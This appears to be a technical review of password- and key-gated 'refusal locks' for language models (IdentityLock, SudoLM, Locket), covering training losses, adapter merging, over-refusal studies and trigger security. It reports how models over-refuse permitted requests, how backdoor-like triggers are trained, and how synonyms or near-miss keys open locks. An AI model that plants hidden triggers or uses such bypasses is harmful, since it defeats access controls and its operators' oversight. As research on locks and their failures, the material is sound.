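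In the older procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers with a high reward r(x, y), but without moving too far from a reference model, which is normally a copy of the language model from before this stage. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − b · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

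where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant b sets how strongly the training discourages such differences. Both DPO and SudoLM use the letter β for this constant, but it has nothing to do with the refusal share.

This problem has a known solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and raises or lowers it according to the reward:

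π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / b) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the calculation by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = b log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + b log Z(x)

They then used a standard assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer y_w to answer y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels. The resulting loss needs no separate reward model:

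L_DPO = −log σ( b log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − b log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The model starts out identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If b is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reference model still builds in a limit on how far the model may drift.

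Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The steps are larger for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this adjustment can make the model's output degenerate.

DPO only compares the two answers, however. The loss can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. A low loss on refusal pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse, because it could write something that appears in none of the pairs.

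### Locking one subject and leaving the rest open

An IdentityLock model should refuse every question that doesn't include the wake words. SudoLM locks only one body of knowledge, such as medicine, which Liu and colleagues call privileged knowledge.

Liu and colleagues considered two simpler arrangements. A company could train a separate model for each group of users, but it would then have to align and maintain all of them. It could also train a single model on all the knowledge and filter its responses. The researchers object that one response may mix public and privileged knowledge, so a filter would block many responses to questions the model could have answered from public knowledge alone.

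Their training data consists of questions with a chosen and a rejected response:

| Question | Key in the prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Yes | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Privileged | No | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Public | No | Detailed answer | Refusal |

The model should also give a detailed answer to a public question that comes with the key, and Liu and colleagues count a refusal of such a question as an error in their tests.

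They give the loss as a sum of two DPO losses:

L_SUDO = L_priv + L_pub

The prompt contains a privileged question with the key in L_priv, and a public question without the key in L_pub. The printed formulas leave out the middle row of the table, which covers privileged questions without the key. Both terms use the detailed answer as the chosen response, so training on them alone would not teach the model to refuse.

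The missing case appears in the paper's rule for building the data, which makes a refusal the preferred response to a privileged question without the key. Pairs of this kind must have been part of the training. The original Llama model gave detailed answers to medical questions with or without a key, so something had to teach it to refuse them. Written out in full, the objective has three terms:

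L = L_DPO(answer over refusal, given key + x_priv) + L_DPO(refusal over answer, given x_priv) + L_DPO(answer over refusal, given x_pub)

If a developer left out the pairs with the key, the model would learn to refuse privileged questions and would probably refuse them from everyone, including clinicians. This is the "one-size-fits-all" safety training that Liu and colleagues set out to replace. Training without the refusal pairs would create no lock.

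Without the public pairs, every remaining prompt that lacks the key would have a refusal as its chosen response, so the model could learn to refuse whenever the key is missing, even when the question is about cooking. That behaviour is correct for IdentityLock but counts as over-refusal in SudoLM. The model already prefers answering such questions to refusing them, so the public pairs teach it little that is new. They preserve that preference while the refusal pairs weaken it.

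The weighting problem is different with DPO, which gives one loss per pair regardless of response length. A refusal therefore doesn't count for less just because it is short. If the developer shuffles all the pairs together, the weight of each kind depends on how many there are, so having few public pairs makes over-refusal more likely.

Liu and colleagues built two locks with this recipe. In one, the privileged subject was medicine. They used about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions, and kept 20% of the data for testing. The refusals have ten wordings, all advising the user to see a healthcare professional, whereas IdentityLock repeats a single sentence. Varied wording might make the model depend less on one exact phrase, but it also gives the model slightly more to learn.

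The other lock covered facts about particular people. It used TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because these people are invented, Liu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on all the profiles, and then locked the information on 10% of them. This seems harder to learn than the medical lock, because questions about locked and open authors look alike and the model has to memorize which names are locked, whereas a medical question is easy to tell from one about history.

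### Keeping ordinary answers fixed while training against attacks

Locket, which He and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026, locks paid features with refusal adapters instead of a password check. Each adapter locks one feature, such as mathematics or SQL (a database language). While the mathematics adapter is attached, the subject of a question works rather like a trigger, since the model should refuse mathematics questions and answer all others.

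The loss for each adapter is

L_lock = L_utility + L_robust

The utility term keeps ordinary answers as they were:

L_utility = mean over D_auth of KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ′)

Here π_θ is the model with the adapter, π_θ′ is a frozen copy of the original, and D_auth contains general conversations unrelated to the locked features. For a single token, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the new model's probability for each possible token and q is the original's. The divergence is zero if the adapter changes nothing, and about 0.37 if it changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 90% and 10%.

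IdentityLock's answer term trains the model towards correct answers from a dataset, and so teaches it a new task. Locket's utility term only trains the model to keep behaving as it did before, mistakes included. This suits a company that already has a good model and wants to restrict it. A new adapter normally changes nothing at first, so the utility term starts at zero and only the refusal training has any effect. The term rises when that training starts to change the model's ordinary conversation. Without the utility term, the adapter could lower its loss by making the model refuse everything.

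The refusal term, L_robust, uses questions x from a dataset for the feature. Each question comes with a fixed refusal c, which tells the user that they are not authorised, and the correct answer r from the dataset. The loss is

L(c, r; δ) = −log π_θ(c | x, δ) − log(1 − π_θ(r | x, δ))

The part with c falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the part with r falls as the correct answer becomes less likely. The symbol δ stands for a set of numbers that the training procedure adds to the model's activations. Those numbers imitate an attack, and each training step has two stages:

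1. The procedure holds the weights fixed and exchanges the roles of c and r. It then searches for the δ that does most to make the model answer and not refuse. The search takes 16 small steps, and whenever δ grows beyond a set size ε, the procedure shrinks it back to the limit.
2. It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses anyway.

A jailbreak changes the prompt, which changes the model's activations. Training can't cover every possible jailbreak, but a model that still refuses under the most damaging small change to its activations should also refuse under many prompts that weren't used in training. This isn't guaranteed, because the search may miss the worst δ, and a clever prompt may move the activations further than ε allows or in layers that the training didn't change. He and colleagues changed the activations at the input and in four of the later layers.

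A developer who set δ to zero would be doing ordinary refusal training, which works on plain requests but gives the model no practice at resisting attacks. Without the term containing c, the model could write anything except the correct answer, such as a wrong answer or nonsense, and the customer would not get the open refusal that an access control needs.

The part with r would have almost no effect on a model that was about to answer correctly if it were applied to a long answer as a whole. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is only about 0.00003, and −log(1 − 0.00003) is practically zero. Applied to each token separately, this part gives a loss of 2.3 for every token at 0.9. He and colleagues presumably calculate it that way, although their formula is written for the whole answer.

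### Why merged adapters refuse too much

A company selling four features has 15 possible combinations of features to lock, and one selling eight has 255. Training a separate adapter for every combination would soon become impractical, so He and colleagues train one adapter to lock each feature and merge the adapters for the features a customer hasn't paid for. Someone who has paid only for mathematics gets a model with the adapters for all the other features. Adding a new feature requires only one new adapter.

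The simplest way to merge adapters is to add their weight changes to those of the original model in each layer:

W′ = W + ΔW¹ + ΔW² + ΔW³ + …

When He and colleagues tried this, the model refused to provide the unlocked features as well. In the worst cases it answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, …". Each adapter has learned to recognise its own subject, but all of them have also learned to refuse in similar ways. Adding the adapters together therefore adds up their shared push towards refusal.

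Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the model refuses when the push towards refusal is greater than 5. Each adapter gives a push of 10 on its own subject and a harmless 2 on any other. A customer has paid for mathematics but not for SQL or two further features:

| Question | SQL adapter alone | Three adapters added | Sum multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL (locked) | 10, refuses | 14, refuses | 5.6, refuses |
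| Mathematics (paid for) | 2, answers | 6, refuses | 2.4, answers |

Each adapter works correctly by itself, but together they lock a feature that the customer has bought. Scaling down their sum fixes this example because the question that should stay locked started with a much larger push toward refusal.

Locket's merging rule scales the sum in a similar way. It uses the spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖ΔW‖, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. Before the service starts, the company calculates a limit for each layer:

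limit = τ · (the largest norm of any single adapter in that layer)

where τ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. When a customer logs in, the server adds up the adapters that the customer needs. If the norm of the sum is over the limit in some layer, the server rescales the sum there:

ΔW → ΔW · limit / ‖ΔW‖

For example, if the strongest single adapter has a norm of 2 and τ is 0.8, the limit is 1.6. A merged matrix with a norm of 4 is over the limit, so the server multiplies it by 0.4. The merged adapters can then never change a layer's activations more strongly than the strongest single adapter could. (One formula in the paper divides by the norm of a single adapter. The pseudocode divides by the norm of the merged matrix, which is what actually brings it down to the limit.)

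The rule shrinks everything in the merged matrix by the same factor, including the parts used to recognise the locked subjects. If τ is too low, the refusals become too weak and the locked features leak. If it is too high, over-refusal returns. He and colleagues found no single value that suited every case, so they chose τ separately for each model and combination of features, using 100 examples from each test set. The chosen values ranged from 0.45 to 0.9. A company that followed the same procedure for eight features would have up to 255 values to choose. That is much less work than training 255 adapters, but it is still some of the work that having one adapter per feature was supposed to avoid.

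## The balance between refusal and task performance

A refusal lock can fail in three ways. It can leak, so that people without the trigger get answers. The model can do its task worse even with the trigger. Or the refusals can spread to requests the model was meant to answer. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse, because adding refusals to the training examples to stop a leak also trains the model to refuse more in general.

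### How many refusals to train on

In IdentityLock, the developer sets the balance with the refusal share, β. Su and colleagues varied β while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on an English subset of XieZhi, a multiple-choice test covering 516 academic disciplines, and measured accuracy with the wake words present.

Accuracy rose until β reached about 0.1. Beyond that, with the separate split, accuracy declined and eventually fell below that of a model fine-tuned the same way without the lock. With the overlap split, extra refusals generally helped, although the gain was again largest near 0.1. The results differ because only the separate split reduces the number of task examples.

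It is odd that refusals would improve accuracy, and Su and colleagues don't explain it. They tested only one model and one subset, so part of the rise may be chance. They also plotted only the accuracy with the wake words, so the sweep doesn't show how few refusals the lock needs.

A β of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the best value could differ in other settings. XieZhi answers are short, and with longer answers the same β could give the refusals much less weight in the loss.

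### The same recipe on seven models

Su and colleagues then used β = 0.1 with the separate split on six open models and on GPT-4o mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. They compared each locked model with a copy fine-tuned the same way but without the lock. The table gives average results for the open models on XieZhi and on MMCU, a set of Chinese exam questions in four subjects. All figures are percentages, and each accuracy pair lists the model without the lock first.

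| Model | XieZhi accuracy | XieZhi locked pass rate | MMCU accuracy | MMCU locked pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 → 68.5 | 0.7 | 44.2 → 47.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.9 → 49.7 | 3.7 | 37.3 → 34.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 75.6 → 78.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 → 75.0 | 0.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 67.5 → 67.3 | 0.2 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 82.0 → 82.1 | 0.1 | 56.5 → 58.9 | 14.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 62.1 → 61.5 | 0.3 | 24.2 → 21.5 | 0.0 |

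On average, the lock reduces accuracy only slightly, and locked models answer few questions without the wake words. But results vary widely between models and subjects, which matters to a firm using one model on one subject. Without the wake words, GLM-4 answered 30% of the psychology questions and 26% of the medical ones, but less than 1% of those on teaching and law. Qwen2 answered almost no questions without the wake words, but its accuracy on law questions fell from 80.5% to 59.5%.

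Mistral had the worst drop on XieZhi, from 50.7% to 36.3% on the same English subset that Su and colleagues used for the sweep. It refused 16% of the questions even with the wake words, and it did worse on those it answered, getting 43% right. If it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, over-refusal accounts for about half of the loss and poorer answers for the other half.

On that subset, GPT-4o mini refused 99% of questions without the wake words, and its accuracy with them was 77%, compared with 70% for the unlocked copy. Every percentage in that test is a whole number, which suggests there were only about 100 questions, so the seven-point gain could easily be chance. On medical dialogues, however, the model answered 19.5% of the queries without the wake words. Long answers may have outweighed the short refusals in the loss, but that can't be the general explanation,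 since Mistral and GLM-4 answered a larger share of queries without the wake words on the MMCU exam than on any dialogue set.

GPT-4o graded the quality of dialogue answers from 1 to 5. On the two medical sets, most scores changed by less than 0.1. The changes were larger on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, where Mistral fell from 3.72 to 3.02 and Llama-2 rose from 3.23 to 3.48. With so few questions, giving up a tenth of the answers may matter more, and the scores are probably noisier.

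### How a high precision score can hide a leak

Liu and colleagues measured SudoLM with three classification scores, counting a detailed answer as a positive result. *Precision* is the fraction of the model's detailed answers that it was allowed to give, so leaks lower it. *Recall* is the fraction of permitted queries that got a detailed answer, so over-refusal lowers it. *Control accuracy* is the fraction of all queries that the model correctly answered or refused.

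These scores depend heavily on how many queries of each kind are in the test. In the test with invented authors, a model that answers every query has a control accuracy of 90.91%, because 4,000 of the 4,400 queries should be answered and the other 400 refused.

Knowing these totals, one can work out the leaks. The locked Llama-2-7B has a recall of 97.43%, so it answered 3,897 of the 4,000 permitted queries. Its precision of 98.26% means that these made up 98.26% of all its answers, which gives 3,966 answers in total. The remaining 69 were leaks. Since the model should have refused only 400 queries, it leaked on 17% of them, despite a precision above 98%. The last two columns apply the same calculation to all six locks:

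| Lock | Model | Control accuracy | Precision | Recall | Leak rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Llama-2-7B | 99.70% | 99.50% | 100% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Medicine | Llama-2-13B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Medicine | Llama-3-8B | 99.80% | 99.67% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Authors | Llama-2-7B | 96.09% | 98.26% | 97.43% | 17% | 2.6% |
| Authors | Llama-2-13B | 98.13% | 99.88% | 98.07% | 1% | 1.9% |
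| Authors | Llama-3-8B | 94.75% | 98.88% | 95.30% | 11% | 4.7% |

The medical lock is nearly perfect, while two of the three author locks, which depend on memorised names, leak quite badly. But the medical test was a fairly easy test of over-refusal, because its public queries were 1,000 questions that GPT-4 wrote on non-medical subjects. Few of them are likely to be close to the boundary, as a question about pets' health or exercise would be.

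To see what the lock did to the model's other abilities, Liu and colleagues used MMLU, MT-Bench (open-ended tasks that GPT-4 grades out of 10) and ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions). The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.13 | 65.2 | 83.1 |
| Medical fine-tuning, no lock | 8.01 | 64.3 | 82.6 |
| Medical lock, with key | 7.97 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
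| Medical lock, without key | 7.91 | 63.9 | 82.1 |
| Author fine-tuning, no lock | 7.52 | 62.7 | 79.5 |
| Author lock, with key | 7.55 | 61.5 | 80.1 |
| Author lock, without key | 7.52 | 61.3 | 79.7 |

Most of the loss in performance comes from the fine-tuning rather than the lock. Memorising 200 invented authors lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points, and locking a tenth of them lowered it by another 1.2. The two Llama-2 models showed the same pattern. The lock also did little harm to performance on the locked subjects when the key was present. With the key, Llama-3's medical answers scored 92.5, compared with 91.8 after the same fine-tuning without a lock.

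With the medical lock, the MMLU score in the table is 63.9 both with and without the key. This is puzzling because MMLU includes medical subjects such as clinical knowledge and professional medicine. If the lock refused those questions, the score without the key should be a few points lower. Perhaps the lock learned to recognise patients' letters to a doctor but not exam questions, in which case the model answers some medical questions without the key and the control test missed this. Or perhaps the MMLU test only compared the probabilities of the answer letters, which wouldn't register a refusal.

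### Locking whole features

He and colleagues tested Locket on mathematics, SQL, text summaries and MMLU, treating each as a paid feature. They measured accuracy on mathematics and MMLU, and word overlap with a reference answer on the other two. Every locked feature scored 0.00, whichever combination they locked. On MMLU this is strong evidence of refusal, because a model that guessed would get about a quarter of the questions right.

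The features that stayed open changed by a few hundredths:

| Open feature | DeepSeek-Math-7B, original | With one other feature locked | Llama-3-8B, original | With one other feature locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.28 | 0.22–0.28 |
| SQL | 0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32–0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.67 | 0.64–0.71 |

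He and colleagues report a loss of at most 7%, meaning percentage points. Llama-3's mathematics score fell the most, from 0.28 to 0.21 when they locked SQL and MMLU together, so a customer who had paid for mathematics would get a quarter fewer correct answers.

These results depend on the scaling factor τ, which limits the strength of the merged adapters. He and colleagues illustrated this by locking mathematics, SQL and summaries on the DeepSeek model and varying τ. At 0.8, the model refused all three locked features, and its MMLU score matched the original's. They used 0.75 for the same combination in the main tests, so a range of values seems to work. They chose τ using examples from the test sets, which may make the results look slightly better than a company would get with new queries.

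Merging mostly fails without the scaling. Of eight other ways of merging three adapters, seven reduced the remaining open feature's score to zero or close to it. The eighth kept that feature working, but the locked features still scored 0.29 to 0.48 on average.

The balance also gets harder to keep as the number of features grows. He et al. added five MMLU subjects, such as law and history, as separate features. With seven of the eight features locked, the locked subjects scored at most 0.11, but the score on philosophy, the only unlocked feature, fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

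### Forgetting and overlap between features

For comparison, He and colleagues trained ordinary password locks, which refuse without the password, by changing the model's own weights instead of adding a removable adapter. On the DeepSeek model, a lock on mathematics alone worked perfectly. Locking SQL as well raised the mathematics score to 0.35, close to the original model's 0.40, so the second lock had mostly undone the first. With summaries locked too, mathematics scored 0.26. Adding circuit breaking made the locks harder to attack but didn't solve this problem. With two features locked, mathematics still scored 0.38 and SQL 0.47.

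He and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a model learned for an earlier one. Training an SQL lock changes weights that the mathematics lock depends on, and the loss doesn't preserve the mathematics refusals unless the new examples include some. Locket avoids this by training each adapter separately on a frozen model, so training the SQL adapter can't alter the mathematics adapter.

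On Llama-3-8B, the password training failed in the opposite direction. Locking mathematics cut the SQL score from 0.88 to 0.01 and the MMLU score from 0.67 to 0.06. He et al. count this as forgetting too, but a model that had forgotten the answers and was guessing would still score about 0.25 on MMLU. The score of 0.06 suggests the trained model was mostly refusing. If so, it had learned to refuse almost everything, and its knowledge may have been intact.

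Feature overlap is a different problem that also affects Locket. MMLU contains mathematics questions, so an adapter trained to refuse MMLU also learns to refuse some mathematics, which is probably why locking MMLU lowered Llama-3's mathematics score by six points. Removing the adapter restores the ability at once, whereas undoing forgetting requires more training. But while the adapter is attached, no choice of τ can fully separate two features that share questions. The company would have to define its features differently, or remove the shared questions from the training data, which He and colleagues suggest as future work.

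### Why refusals spread to similar requests

Recent studies of safety training help to explain over-refusal, although none uses a trigger. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Two of the models then gave safe responses to over 90% of harmful prompts. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process".

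They traced the spread to how a training step on one prompt affects another. Let x be the prompt in the training step, x′ another prompt, and z the model's raw scores for each possible first token of its response. Each prompt has a matrix of gradients, ∇z, which lists how much every score would change if each weight changed slightly. The product of the two matrices is

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)ᵀ

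If K is large, the weight changes that alter the response to x also alter the response to x′, so a step that makes refusal more likely on x also makes it more likely on x′, roughly in proportion to K. Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes stayed high throughout fine-tuning. For a while, the model had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes.

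In a password lock, the two prompts can be the same question with and without the trigger. K should then be very large, so every refusal in the training set will also make the model more likely to refuse when the trigger is present. Only the triggered answers counteract this. The same reasoning suggests that a lock on one subject needs permitted examples close to the subject's boundary, since examples from distant subjects have little effect there.

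Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, obtained direct evidence for this. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refused anything, using a weighted sum of a refusal loss on harmful prompts and an answer loss on harmless ones. As harmless data they used either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 prompts made by removing the harmful part of each harmful prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model then refused:

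| Test of harmless prompts | Before training | General instructions | Matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| SQL tasks | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Koala (ordinary user questions) | 5 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset (harmful-looking prompts) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |

The 248 matched prompts reduced over-refusal far more than a general set about ninety times larger, though a lot remained on the hardest prompts. They also slightly reduced safety, with attack success rates rising from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8% on three tests. SudoLM's medical lock and Locket both use general material to protect ordinary behaviour, so near misses might be worth adding to either.

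The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and only 256 refusals. They took each refusal apart into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that followed. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, the model answered:

- 39% after training on the stock sentence followed by reasons;
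- 55% when the stock sentence came in 15 different wordings;
- 71% after training on the reasons alone;
- 80% when the reasons also named the specific thing the user had asked for.

Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or less in all four cases. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed between the variants Kim and Kim tested, so a developer who checks only those benchmarks would miss the problem.

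Kim and Kim conclude that a stock refusal sentence teaches the model to link refusal to surface features of the prompt. This is bad for a lock on one subject, where the model has to understand what the user is asking. In IdentityLock, the model is supposed to react to a surface feature, the missing wake words, so a fixed sentence may do no harm. For a subject lock, the refusal could name the subject the account doesn't cover, which would keep it clear to the customer but make it less formulaic. Nobody seems to have tested this on a lock.

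### Setting the refusal rate after training

β and the loss weights fix the balance during training, so changing it means training again. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, found a way to adjust it afterwards. They put a special token at the start of every training response, one kind for refusals and another for answers. The finished model therefore begins by producing one of the two tokens, and its probability for the refusal token, p, works as a score for how strongly it leans towards refusing. The operator picks a threshold T, and the software inserts the refusal token whenever

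p > T

Refusals increase as T is lowered and decrease as it is raised. The rest of the response usually matches the token it began with, but in one test, 46 of the 323 responses that began with the answer token were refusals.

Jain and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions that it should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. After ordinary refusal training, it wrongly refused 31.8% of the questions it should have answered. Adding about 1,000 examples of answering such questions to the roughly 10,000 refusals in the training data reduced this rate to 18.2%, and adding refusal tokens reduced it to 13.3% before any threshold adjustment.

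They also used a separate token for each of five reasons for refusing. Lowering the threshold T to 0.1 for two of these tokens raised correct refusals from about 85% to 90% in one category and 94% in the other, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refusal token at the same threshold, wrong refusals reached 22.8%. A company selling several features could presumably use one token per feature, and tighten the lock on one feature without changing the others.

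Adjusting the threshold only trades leaks for over-refusals, so it can't fix a model that confuses the two kinds of request. The threshold also works only while the operator controls the software, since a user who could insert the answer token would have a good chance of bypassing the refusal. Jain and colleagues did not combine the tokens with a password.

### Which comparisons between the methods are valid

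It is tempting to line up the results for IdentityLock, SudoLM and Locket and pick a winner, but the three groups measured different things:

| | Leaks | Loss of task performance, compared with | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdentityLock | Fraction of queries that get through without the wake words | The same fine-tuning without a lock | Fraction refused with the wake words |
| SudoLM | Precision | The original model, and the same fine-tuning without a lock | Recall |
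| Locket | Task score on locked features | The original model | No separate measure |

Locket's scores and IdentityLock's locked pass rates measure different things. A model that answered every locked mathematics problem wrongly would score zero in Locket but have a locked pass rate of 100% in IdentityLock. When He and colleagues compared ways of merging adapters, they defined the refusal rate as 100 minus the task score. This counts every wrong answer as a refusal, so the original DeepSeek model has a refusal rate of 60% on mathematics problems.

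Across nine locks and four kinds of adversarial prompting, 12% to 97% of attacks succeeded against the password-trained models and at most 5% against Locket. These figures have a similar weakness, because an attack counted as successful if the response lacked a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "unable". Keyword counting misses refusals worded differently and mistakes apologetic answers for refusals. Xue and colleagues counted refusals in the same way. These errors are less of a problem with models that repeat one trained sentence, as Locket's do, than with current models in general. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that recent models refuse in so many ways that such patterns no longer work, and it uses another language model as the judge.

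Small differences are also hard to interpret. With mathematics and SQL locked, Llama-3's MMLU score under Locket rose from 0.67 to 0.73. An adapter trained only to refuse is very unlikely to have taught the model new facts, so something else, such as answer format, must be able to move the score by six points. Losses of two or three points in the same tests therefore mean very little. Khan's tests of K-OTG are smaller still, with about 20 items each. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94% to 67% for one model and rose from 35% to 40% for the other. Both were compared with the original models, so the results don't separate the effect of the lock from that of the fine-tuning.

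Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Su and colleagues' locked models can be compared with their unlocked copies, and SudoLM's medical lock with its author lock once the scores are converted into leak rates. The closest to a common test across studies is MMLU on Llama-3-8B, where SudoLM's medical lock lowered the score by 1.3 points and Locket's single locks changed it by between −3 and +4. Both effects are small, but the locks cover different subjects, so the figures can't rank the two methods. He and colleagues did test their password locks on the same models and tasks as Locket. Locket clearly did better, but the password locks used a recipe designed for one hidden ability, and the comparison didn't include IdentityLock or SudoLM as their makers trained them.

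## The trigger: how precisely it is learned and who can hold it

Most tests of refusal locks compare the exact trigger with no trigger. But someone trying to get past a lock will probably try something else, such as a similar word or a made-up password. This may work, because the model can learn to treat a much broader range of inputs as the trigger than the string its developers chose.

### Kinds of trigger

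SudoLM's key is a string of ten tokens that Liu and colleagues picked at random from the model's vocabulary and converted to text. The string is meaningless, so it doesn't change the sense of the question, and it is very unlikely to appear in an ordinary prompt. Users put it in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before their message.

IdentityLock uses names and wake phrases, which people can remember. Su and colleagues compared ordinary English words, invented words, and whole sentences built around either. With the right trigger, the model was about equally accurate in every case. The choice therefore makes little difference to authorised users, but it matters a lot to someone trying to guess the trigger.

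A trigger can also be a format, like the Spanish problems with plain-text notation that Greenblatt and colleagues used, or a meaning, like the year given in the prompt, which the Sleeper Agents models reacted to. A date can be worded in many ways, so a model meant to react to one has to recognise many different inputs. Anyone can mention a year or write in Spanish, so dates and formats are poor secrets and suit test models and backdoors better than paid access.

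### Why near misses can open a lock

In IdentityLock's training data, every question comes with either the exact wake words or none. If the wake word is "Vivid", at least three rules fit this data perfectly:

- answer if the prompt starts with "Vivid";
- answer if it starts with a word that means something like "vivid";
- answer if there is any extra word before the question.

All three give the same loss, so the training data doesn't favour the first. Which one the model learns depends on how it already represents words. "Vivid" and "vibrant" produce similar activations because they have similar meanings. Training the model to answer when it sees one can therefore make it answer when it sees the other, just as training it to refuse one prompt makes it refuse similar ones.

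Suppose that the lock depends on a single score inside the model, which is 0 for a plain question and 10 for a question after "Vivid". Any cut-off between 0 and 10 separates the training examples. If "Vibrant" scores 9 and "Spark" scores 4, then with a cut-off of 5 "Vibrant" also opens the lock but "Spark" does not, while with a cut-off of 3 both do.

Developers can narrow the trigger by adding wrong passwords to the training data, each answered with a refusal. Greenblatt and colleagues did something similar with their decoys, but from chess moves the model learns only that not every odd sentence unlocks the behaviour. To stop synonyms of the password from working, developers would probably need to include synonyms among the wrong passwords. Safety training can also narrow the trigger by accident.

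### What happened with synonyms

Su and colleagues tested how far the trigger spreads. They locked one model with "Vivid" and another with the invented name "SylphicMind", then tried three similar words and three unrelated strings on each:

| Real trigger | Substitute | Queries answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Bright | 99.8% | 60.9% |
| Vivid | Lively | 99.8% | 60.0% |
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100% | 60.0% |
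| Vivid | Spark | 33.1% | 20.5% |
| Vivid | Echo | 17.3% | 11.0% |
| Vivid | Random characters | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.8% | 60.6% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SylphicMind | SpiritConsciousness | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SylphicMind | Echo, Spark or random characters | 0% | 0% |

Every synonym of "Vivid" unlocked the model trained with that trigger. Unrelated words also unlocked it for some questions, and its answers were then as good as usual. With "Spark", "Echo" and each of the three synonyms, between 60% and 63% of the answers it gave were correct. A wrong word therefore seems to unlock the model completely for some questions and not at all for others.

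The "SylphicMind" lock was much tighter, except with "EtherealMind", the only one of the three near-synonyms that shares the real trigger's ending. The model may have learned to react mainly to "Mind", in which case "BananaMind" might work too. Su and colleagues didn't try a name like that, so it's hard to tell whether the model was responding to meaning or spelling.

They conclude that invented words are safer, which is plausible but rests on one trigger of each kind. They also point out that someone working through a dictionary would cause a long run of refusals, which the operator could notice. That defence is reasonable for "SylphicMind" but weaker for "Vivid", where an intruder could get useful answers after only a few tries.

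A wake phrase that contains the model's name is also easier to guess if the company uses that name in public. An intruder then has to guess only the words around it, and a greeting like "Hey!" is easy to guess.

### How hard a random key is to guess

SudoLM's key has no synonyms. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as Llama 2's does, the number of possible ten-token keys is

32,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁴⁵

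At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take more than 10³¹ years.

However, this counts the strings that exist, and what matters to an intruder is how many of them the model accepts. If a fraction f of all strings opens the lock, random guessing takes about 1/f attempts on average. The table shows how much this depends on the rule the model has learned. The rules are hypothetical:

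| What opens the lock | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right ten tokens | 10⁴⁵ |
| At least five of the ten tokens in the right places | 10²⁰ |
| The right first two tokens, whatever follows | 10⁹ |
| Any one token in the right place | 3,200 |
| Any ten odd tokens | 1 |

The figure of 10⁴⁵ therefore measures security only if the model has learned the exact string. Fine-tuning does not guarantee this, unlike an ordinary password check, which compares the characters one by one.

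Liu and colleagues tested wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length. All three of their models refused every privileged question with every wrong key, for both the medical lock and the author lock. They conclude that the lock requires an exact match.

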